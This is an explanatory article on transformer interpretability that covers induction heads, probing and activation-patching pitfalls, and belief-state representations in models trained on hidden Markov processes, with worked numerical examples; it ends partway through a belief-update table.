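# How attention lets transformers hold and update several hypotheses in parallel

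## How does attention move information from one position to another?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of text pieces and, in language models such as GPT-3 and Claude, outputs a probability for every piece that could come next. An unfinished text often leaves several possibilities open. "Bank" may turn out to mean a lender or the side of a river, and a list may be following either of two patterns. To predict text well, a network must either settle on one possibility early or carry several forward and shift weight among them as more words come in. Each possibility is a hypothesis, meaning one of several mutually exclusive options about the input, the process that produced it, or its continuation.

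A transformer processes all the words of its input at once, whereas recurrent networks, an older design, read one word at a time and rewrote a single running summary at each word. In a transformer, only attention carries information between words, so what the model can do with several hypotheses depends heavily on what attention can copy, and from which positions to which.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

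A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token takes up one position in the sequence. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and maintains one vector per position from input to output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and later work on transformer internals has largely kept their vocabulary. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

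A transformer is a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3), and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. Both parts compute something from the residual stream and add the result back to it. Because they add to the stream rather than overwrite it, what one layer writes stays available until a later layer cancels it, and different layers can keep different content in different directions of the same vector. This is why a single position might have room for more than one hypothesis. But that room is limited. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

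After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

### What one attention head computes

An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own learned matrices. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. A head computes a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at every position. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the keys at $i$ and at every earlier position, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values:

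$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key vector, helps prevent vanishing gradients in the softmax during training (Kadem and Zheng's 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). The formula comes from the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer.

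The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the weights $a_{ij}$, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what the head adds given those weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head reads from, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies. They justify the split with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In a model without MLPs (and leaving aside normalization), the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so attention is nonlinear only in how it computes the weights.

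The split also limits what one head can express. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit matches "keep" with the current word, "in" or "at", but the OV circuit operates on "keep" alone and raises the probabilities of "mind" and "bay" together. The head therefore keeps both continuations active but cannot match each to its own preposition.

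The softmax makes every attention weight positive or zero and makes the weights sum to one, so a match at one position takes weight away from all the others. When nothing matches, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it tends to go to a default position, often a special token at the start of the text, whose value vector is small enough that copying it has little effect. Because weights cannot be negative, some of the belief-updating models discussed later have to use heads in pairs. A head also combines what it reads from several positions into one weighted sum, from which the separate contributions may no longer be recoverable.

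Attention heads in the same layer all read the same incoming residual stream, and each adds its output back to it, usually within a small subspace (commonly 64 or 128 dimensions). Two heads can therefore retrieve different candidates in the same layer, but no head can use what they retrieved until the next layer.

### Depth, the causal mask and the cache

Within a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to next-token prediction, only the layers run in sequence. A model with 96 layers performs 96 rounds of attention and MLP computation whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. An earlier head's output can feed into a later head's query, changing what it matches, or into its keys, changing which positions get matched. It can also feed into the values, changing what the later head copies. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition.

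The condition $j \le i$ in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a position read only itself and earlier positions. In practice the network adds minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, which sets its weight to exactly zero. Most large language models use this mask, but masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens anywhere in a text, do not. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports heads in such models that find their source by matching the following token as well as the preceding one.

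The sentences "She walked to the bank and watched the river" and "She walked to the bank and cashed a cheque" produce identical vectors at "bank" in every layer, because information from later words cannot reach that position. If the network uses "river" to revise its interpretation of "bank", it has to do so at "river" or a later position, by attending to "bank" and combining the information there with the new evidence.

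The keys and values at a position never change once the network has computed them, so software that generates text stores them, layer by layer, in a key-value cache. For each new token, the network computes one new query, key and value per head, compares the new query with the stored keys, and mixes the stored values. The cache is in effect a growing record of what each position contained when its token was processed, and any revision happens in how new positions read that record.

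Information also moves only upwards through the layers. A head in layer 10 reads the output of layer 9 at other positions. The final layer's output at one position can therefore affect other positions only through the token the model emits.

### A worked example: the induction head

Elhage and colleagues found a two-layer copying mechanism, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it across 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them. It needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies each token into the next position.

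Take the sequence A B … A C … A, where the dots stand for tokens other than A. In the first layer, the previous-token head writes "the token before this was A" at the position of B and at the position of C. In the second layer, the induction head at the last A forms a query that matches exactly this mark. The keys at B and C both carry it. Suppose that both matches have the same score $s$ and that all other scores are negligible. Each match then gets a weight of

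$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{s}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

and the OV circuit adds half a copy of B and half a copy of C to the residual stream at the last A. Both continuations are now present in one vector.

The next token is B, and A later appears again, which gives A B … A C … A B … A. At the newest A, the induction head has three matches with equal scores, and two of them hold B.

| Position of the head | Matches it can read | Share of B | Share of C |
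|---|---|---|---|
| second A | B | 1 | 0 |
| third A | B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| fourth A | B, C, B | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The rows above the last remain correct after the last one is added. The third A keeps its even split because the evidence that would tilt it lies to its right, where it cannot attend. The fourth A counts again from the positions that hold B and C. In a two-layer model, it cannot start from the third A's split and adjust it, because the induction head is in the last layer and no later layer can read its output. A deeper model could in principle read an earlier split and amend it, but the basic mechanism is a new count at every position.

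Small transformers do learn this tally. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models without MLPs on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. Each sequence had a different random table of transition probabilities, so the models could predict well only by estimating the table from the sequence itself. The trained models attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, and their predictions were close to optimal. Early in training, the models gave every token equal probability. They then predicted tokens according to their overall frequency in the sequence, and only after a sudden transition did they use frequencies conditional on the current token.

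Equal scores and negligible leftover weights are idealizations. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows what happens without them. If the scores are finite, non-matching positions keep a little weight, and the mix shifts towards the overall token frequencies. If the head compares the last two tokens instead of only the last, and each matching token adds $\beta$ to the score, a full match gets $e^{\beta}$ times the weight of a half match. At $\beta = 3$ this ratio is about 20, so a little extra context is enough to break the tie between B and C.

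A start token can receive a fixed amount of attention weight and add equally to every token's share, which amounts to adding a constant to each count. With five tokens in the vocabulary and a constant of one, the shares at the third A become 2/7 each for B and C, and 1/7 for each of the three tokens that never followed A. At the fourth A, they become 3/8 for B and 1/4 for C. In this setting, these shares exactly match the estimates of an ideal observer who started by treating all transition tables as equally likely. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in the transformers they trained, including standard ones with an MLP.

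The shares in the table are amounts of copied content, and an ordinary transformer needs one more step to turn them into probabilities. The final softmax exponentiates, so logits of 2/3 and 1/3 would give odds of about 1.4 to 1 instead of the 2 to 1 ratio of the counts. The transformer therefore has to take logarithms before the softmax. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a circuit in which an MLP after the two attention layers can do this by computing log-probabilities from the averaged copy.

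### Induction heads in large models

It is less clear how far the example carries over to large language models. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most of in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer, as strong and causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for large ones. Researchers have since used newer tools to examine individual cases. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". The heads responsible matched partly on a component of the activations that represents "name of an aunt or uncle". When the researchers removed that component from the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted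 generic aunt names instead. They intervened only on the QK circuit, and on a single prompt.

The match need not be a literal token either. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that attends from "gleam", near the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The QK circuit matches on the vowel sound, and the OV circuit copies the line break as a literal induction head would. The paper also describes a head with three unrelated jobs, one of which is linking the two halves of a split year such as 1776. It is therefore doubtful that a head is the right unit for holding "a hypothesis". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also reports that, in a small language model, the learned components that determine what attention copies are not confined to single heads.

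An even split between rival matches may also be unusual in large models. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested open models on texts with several competing earlier episodes. Disabling the strongest induction heads often spread probability over candidates from different episodes in cases where the intact model had favoured the right one. This suggests that the heads normally help single out one match, presumably by using more context than the last token. However, the effect on the token right after the repeated one was small. Disabling these heads lowered its probability more than disabling random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons, with a median difference of a few hundred-thousandths.

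Researchers can explain most parts of attention better than they can explain what determines each competing position's share. Kamath and colleagues' method breaks down each position's score, but it does not automatically show why one position received more weight than another in the softmax. Luger and colleagues list as an open question how often heads rely on this competition, for example to read from one kind of token if it is present and from another kind if it is not.

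## What would show that a model is tracking several hypotheses at once?

An induction head with two equally good matches produces a next-token distribution with two peaks. But a spread-out distribution is not enough to show that a model is tracking several hypotheses, because a network can also flatten its output without representing the alternatives separately.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes one way that GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and several other models flatten their output probabilities. A few "entropy neurons" in the last layer write almost entirely into directions that have hardly any direct effect on the logits. But they lengthen the residual stream vector, and the final normalization step divides by its length, so all the logits shrink together. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and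 0.02. If the logits halve, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The two less likely tokens have gained probability although the network has computed nothing new about either. Entropy neurons also lower the model's confidence when it continues repeated text, so even in the induction setting, some of the spread may have nothing to do with competing matches earlier in the text.

### Four tests

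Tracking requires more than uncertainty. The model has to represent the hypotheses, revise them with evidence and use them in its output. Four tests cover this:

1. Readability: researchers can read each hypothesis from the activations.
2. Coexistence: the hypotheses are present in the same forward pass.
3. Updating: their weights move the right way when evidence arrives.
4. Use: changing one hypothesis inside the model changes the output as predicted.

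When the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives an exact standard for updating. It multiplies the odds of two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the new evidence. Suppose A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the next word is twice as likely under B. The odds of A to B go from 3 to 2 to 3 to 4, and A falls to about 0.43. A model whose weight on A falls only to 0.55 has updated in the right direction but by too little.

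A reading at one moment can miss differences that only matter later. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) save a hidden state before choosing the model's next task, then compare states by how the model responds to many possible follow-up tasks. Two states can support the same answer now but diverge under a later task. Similarly, two states might both assign A a probability of 0.6, while only one shifts towards B when new evidence favours B. The researchers tested their method on 16 small transformers whose internal routing they had fixed in advance, and it identified the routing correctly in 14.

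A model that passes one test may fail another. Some of the language-model studies discussed later test sentence features by intervening on them, while others find beliefs that researchers can decode but not steer.

### The averaging trap

Coexistence is probably the easiest test to pass by accident, because most experiments average over many prompts. Suppose one model commits fully to A on 60 of 100 prompts and fully to B on the other 40, so its average weight on A is 0.6. A second model that gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4 on every prompt has the same average, but only the second model holds both hypotheses in a single forward pass.

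| Measurement | 60 prompts commit to A, 40 to B | All 100 hold A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight on A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of that weight across prompts | 0.49 | 0 |
| Mean of (weight on A × weight on B) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Prompts whose output changes if researchers remove A | 60 | 100 |
| Mean weight on A after evidence twice as likely under B | 0.6 | 0.43 |

Every row except the first distinguishes the two cases, as long as researchers measure each prompt separately before summarizing the results. The fourth row assumes that the model uses the hypotheses it holds. The last assumes Bayesian updating, under which a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero however strong the evidence for it.

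Suppose researchers train a small classifier to read the probability of A from the activations on each prompt, using data where A is right 60% of the time. If the activations contain nothing useful, the classifier will output 0.6 on every prompt, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model holds both hypotheses. Researchers can rule this out by using prompts that differ in how strongly they favour A and checking that the classifier's output follows those differences.

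### One position or several

A model can store coexisting hypotheses in two ways. It can keep a superposed state, which is one vector at one position that is a weighted sum of the vectors for several candidates. Or it can keep each candidate at its own position and let later positions choose among them through attention. (A superposed state is not the same as feature superposition, in which a network stores more features than a vector has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.)

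Activation patching can show whether the candidates sit at separate positions or together in one vector. Researchers save an activation from a run on one prompt, paste it into a run on another, and see how the output changes. In the induction example, the prompt is A B … A C … A, and the patches could come from a run on A D … A E … A. Between the two layers, the candidates are still at separate positions. If researchers patch only the position of B, the induction head copies D from there and C from the other match, so the prediction becomes half D, half C. After the second layer, the vector at the last A contains both candidates. Patching that position replaces both and gives half D, half E, while patching the position of B no longer changes the prediction. To change only B at this stage, researchers would have to edit part of a vector, which is harder to do cleanly.

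When patching, the layer matters as much as the position because the network computes its prediction from the vector at the last position. A late enough patch there controls the output regardless of how the model stored the candidates earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the general point that an activation copied from a late layer already reflects everything that fed into it.

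### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small model, often just a linear map, that researchers train to predict some property from activations. It may succeed because the activations contain the property, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can only learn such labels by memorizing them. On activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The larger probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that the activations contain this property, because that probe can memorize more.

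The control task assumes that the activations carry no information about the random labels, which may be false. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite.

Position is a particular confound in studies of belief. Evidence accumulates over a text, so a probe that detects only position can often predict what a well-informed reader would believe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes that predict which hidden states will work when patched, since states from earlier in the chain work more often. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so position alone gives a probe no advantage over the control.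 All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing cannot support. Low probe accuracy also does not show that the information is absent.

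### Interventions

Patching can directly test whether a model uses particular activations. Pasting activations from a clean run into a corrupted one (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the originals are necessary for it. If two hypotheses predict the same next word, either may be enough to produce it, and noising one will then make it look irrelevant. If the output depends on both of two components, denoising either one alone restores nothing. A good experiment on rival hypotheses therefore tests the model at a point where they predict different words.

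Networks also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. In their "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many once they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, which suggests that those heads had been compensating for the intervention.

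The result also depends on the prompts. A patch reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, and *Information Flow Routes* (2024) notes that the findings vary with the template and do not extend beyond it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the metric and the method of corrupting the prompt can also change the interpretation. It gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push models into abnormal states.

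*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports a controlled test of whether a model uses information about a graph's structure. The model read long sequences of transitions on a graph that was either a grid or a ring. Adding a "grid minus ring" direction to its activations in ring contexts recovered about 45% of the logit difference between the two cases. Reversing the direction reversed the effect, while random directions of the same length and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Patching the final position also raised the scores of graph neighbours whose connection had never appeared in the corrupted context, so the patch was not just replaying transitions that the model had seen. These results are good evidence that the model uses information about the graph, but they do not establish that grid and ring were both represented in one forward pass.

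Changing one hypothesis inside a superposed state means patching a single direction, and this can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. The first and third neurons copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the first neuron has no effect. An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of −1 flips every sign. Patching the first run along the sum of the first two neurons, using values from the second run, changes the activations to (0, −1, 1) and the output to −1. Patching the third neuron, which normally determines the output, would give the same result. But this patch instead used variation in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output,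 to activate the second, which is normally zero.

One check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and see whether the effect survives. Another is to compare the effect with that of patching the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in a language model where an illusory direction in an MLP lowered a logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP scored −8% on the same measure. But a direction that the original researchers had validated also had a larger effect than the whole-state patch, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that a direction is illusory. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

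Researchers can also cut a single attention link by setting its score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. The softmax then redistributes the lost weight among the remaining positions. In the induction example, cutting the link to B raises C's share from a half to one, so the experiment strengthens one hypothesis while removing the other. Setting B's weight to zero after the softmax instead leaves C's share at a half. With either method, information about B can still arrive through a third position that read B earlier.

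### Attention weights as explanations

A plot of a head splitting its attention between two candidates is better treated as a source of ideas for interventions than as a result, because it can make a model look like it is tracking both without matching what the model computes. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such plots explain anything. Kadem and Zheng recount how Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that gave the same predictions, and how Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little. On their account, Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it matches what the model computes).

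An even split of attention between two positions does not establish that a model is tracking two hypotheses, because the OV circuit may copy almost nothing from one position, or the same thing from both. Attention to a single position does not show that the model has settled on one hypothesis either, since that position may contain a superposed state. The attended token can also be unrelated to the information the head uses. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to places that do not belong together. It attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

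### Why a head attends where it does

Sparse autoencoders break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can interpret many of these features. If features for two readings of a sentence are active together, that suggests the model is tracking both readings. This evidence is indirect, because the label on a feature is an interpretation and retraining the autoencoder with another random seed can yield different features. Training also favors having few active features, so the features may omit a weakly held hypothesis and leave it in the reconstruction error.

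Attribution graphs map how such features influence one another and the output. The original method held the attention patterns fixed to keep these influences linear, which left out the competition between positions. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The original method's graph showed "B" leading to the answer "B", but not why the model had picked that option over the others.

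In 2025 Kamath and colleagues added the missing step. They write the residual streams at the query and key positions as sums of features $f_m$ and $g_n$ with strengths $a_m$ and $b_n$. Leaving out bias and error terms, the attention score before scaling becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \, f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, g_n$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the match. In the multiple-choice case, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The researchers confirmed the feature's role by weakening it there and adding it to other options. The options were at separate positions, and attention selected one. But the model had marked that option as correct before these heads read it, and error terms hid part of how it did so.

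The method also found heads that check whether two things fit. The model used "concordance heads", which attend when colour and fruit agree, to answer whether a banana is yellow, and "discordance heads", which attend when they clash, to answer whether it is red. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. This shows that the model uses the check to answer, but the features for a plausible and a discordant statement were each active in only one of the two prompts. An average over both prompts would include both features even though they were never active together.

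The competition between positions has proved harder to explain. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to rebuild whole attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, but the simplest version of their method could not reproduce the patterns faithfully with a reasonable number of active pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components.

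### Attention superposition

Finding a single head that carries a hypothesis may be impossible if several heads carry it together. In attention superposition, one attentional function is spread over several heads, each of which may also contribute to other functions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that learned to pack five such functions into two heads, though this tended to happen only when each function copied a small part of the residual stream.

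Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention superposition, in which a function is spread across several heads, in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a replacement for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could draw on any mix of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. A similar comparison suggested that some functions also extend across layers. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how compactly researchers can describe the heads. Luger and colleagues (2026) suspect that attention superposition occurs but say they have no confirmed example in a real large language model. If it does occur, removing one head would weaken a hypothesis without eliminating it, and might disturb unrelated computations.

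## How can attention update beliefs without stepping through the sequence?

Nobody knows exactly how much weight a good reader should give each meaning of "bank", so it is hard to check on ordinary text whether a model updates by the right amount. Researchers therefore train small transformers on sequences generated by a random process they designed. This lets them calculate the ideal belief after every token and compare it with the model's activations.

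### Hidden Markov models and belief states

The process is usually a hidden Markov model (HMM). It has a few hidden states, and at each step it randomly stays in its current state or moves to another, and emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens. The rival hypotheses are "the process is now in state 1", "the process is now in state 2" and so on, and the observer's belief state is a probability distribution over them.

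Much of the research uses a family of HMMs called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays in the same state. It then emits a token. Each state has a matching token (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3), which it emits with probability $\alpha$. It emits each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the process stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits the matching token 60% of the time.

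Bayes' rule gives the ideal belief. Let $T^{(z)}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits token $z$. If the current belief is the row vector $\eta$, the belief after token $z$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of the token.

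Suppose the tokens are A and then B. Before any token arrives, the observer gives each state probability 1/3, which is how often Mess3 visits each state in the long run. After A, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process may then move, which spreads the belief to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). Token B has probability 0.6 in state 2 and 0.2 in the others. Multiplying the belief by these probabilities gives (0.096, 0.156, 0.052), and dividing by the sum gives about (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 is still almost twice as likely as state 3 because of the earlier A.

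### Why the recursion looks like a problem

Each belief in this calculation depends on the one before it. A recurrent network could follow the same steps, but a transformer layer cannot read its own output from an earlier position. A transformer could compute the belief after the first token in layer 1, the belief after the second in layer 2, and so on, but a four-layer model would run out of layers after four tokens.

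Apart from the normalization, the belief after many tokens is a product of matrices, which can be grouped in any way, so the calculation doesn't have to run from left to right. A computer can multiply neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then pairs of the results, and process eight tokens in three rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) uses this kind of grouping in a purpose-built layer for a related case, in which the hidden state is a continuous quantity with Gaussian noise.

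An ordinary attention head, though, can only add vectors with positive weights, and cannot multiply matrices from different positions. If the hidden state never changed, adding would be enough, because the log-probabilities of the separate tokens would sum. In Mess3 the state does change, so older evidence has to count for less, and the effect of each new token depends on the belief that came before it.

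### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that transformers trained on such data end up with the right beliefs in their activations. They trained a four-layer transformer, with one head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream, to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences with $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. The training data contained only tokens, with no labels for states or beliefs. They then ran the trained model on every possible input sequence, calculated the ideal belief for each, and used linear regression to map the residual stream after the last layer to the three probabilities in that belief.

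Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents an even split. When Shai and colleagues plotted the ideal beliefs for all sequences, the points formed a fractal. Each token pulls every possible belief towards one corner, so the whole pattern consists of three distorted copies of itself, each made of three smaller copies. The linear map recovered this fractal from the activations in considerable detail. In the plane the map picked out, the vector at each position is a superposition of the three hidden states, weighted by their probabilities.

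A regression on 64 dimensions might produce an impressive shape by accident, so the researchers ran several controls:

- They repeated the regression at different stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the fit improved as the model's predictions did.
- They fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. The error was similar to that of the full regression.
- They shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, which kept the target shape but destroyed its connection to the inputs. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

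Each sequence has its own ideal belief and its own point in the plot, so the averaging trap is not a concern here. But Mess3 is a weak test of whether the model represents anything beyond its next-token prediction. With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, for example, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in state 1. Any network that predicts the next token perfectly must therefore contain the same information as the belief state, in some form, just before its output.

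Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, Random-Random-XOR. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. An observer who joins midway has to work out where the process is in its cycle, which gives 36 distinct belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The researchers couldn't recover these beliefs well from any single layer, but they could from the concatenated activations of all layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model therefore distinguished beliefs that predict the same next token but differ in what they predict for later ones.

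The linear representation of beliefs is an empirical finding, and prediction doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

Later experiments have used less artificial data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that beliefs can be read out linearly from a model trained on text with a planted hidden variable that takes eight values. A control model that had been trained on the eight states equally often, but had not learned how one constrains the next, came within about 0.08 of that model's $R^2$. Most of the fit may therefore come from recognizing which state is active, and less from knowing how the states follow one another. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that beliefs about HMMs can be decoded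 linearly from pretrained language models when the HMMs' output appears in the prompt.

### Does the output depend on these beliefs?

Shai and colleagues said they had not tested whether the network uses its belief states to perform Bayesian updates. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) later tested whether the same trained network's output depends on those states. They shifted the activations so that a probe's reading moved to a chosen belief, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the chosen belief implies.

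| Method of finding the belief plane | Error in reading beliefs | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for the most effective plane | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression predicted the beliefs from the activations most accurately, but moving the activations along the directions it found barely changed the output. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, was about 40 times less accurate, yet its directions steered the output almost as well as those found by a search designed for steering.

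The formula for the probe's weights explains the difference. Along each principal direction of the activations (the independent directions that PCA, or principal component analysis, extracts from the data), the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero. A direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.00001 then gets a weight of 100, while one with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5 gets only 0.2. Ordinary regression can thus rely on directions in which the activations hardly vary, even if the network makes no use of them. In this network, the variance along the directions it found was hundreds of millions of times smaller than along those found by ridge regression.

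The network's output therefore depends on a representation of the belief, although that representation does not lie along the directions that the most accurate probe would suggest. Emneby and colleagues intervened after the final normalization step, where no other position can read the result. Their experiment shows that the network uses the belief to make predictions, but it does not show how the network built that belief from the tokens.

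### A sum of independent corrections

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism for how transformers form geometric representations of beliefs. The researchers trained one-layer transformers with one or two heads on Mess3 and examined the residual stream between attention and the MLP, and again after the MLP. The later activations formed the fractal of ideal beliefs, while the earlier ones formed a different fractal. The researchers used PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation without any information about beliefs, so neither shape could have come from fitting a probe to the expected answer.

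They explained the earlier fractal by asking what Bayesian updating would look like if it had to fit into an attention head. What a head copies from a position can depend on the token there, but not on how that token combines with the others in the sequence. So each token has to make its own separate contribution. If $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $\pi$ is the long-run distribution, the constrained belief is

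$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

The term in brackets is the shift in belief that token $z_s$ would cause if it were the only token an observer had received. The formula adds these shifts to $\pi$.

In Mess3, a shift in belief fades at a constant rate. Its entries sum to zero because any probability one state gains must come from the others. Each step of the transition matrix multiplies such a vector by $\zeta = 1 - 3x$, the matrix's only eigenvalue other than 1. At $x = 0.15$, $\zeta$ is 0.55, so a token's contribution shrinks to 55% of its previous size with each step. An A that has just arrived shifts the belief by (0.267, −0.133, −0.133), and an A from $n$ steps ago shifts it by $0.55^n$ times as much.

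For the tokens A and then B, the calculation is:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run distribution | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Shift from B, the current token | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Shift from A, one step back | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Sum | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Full Bayesian belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

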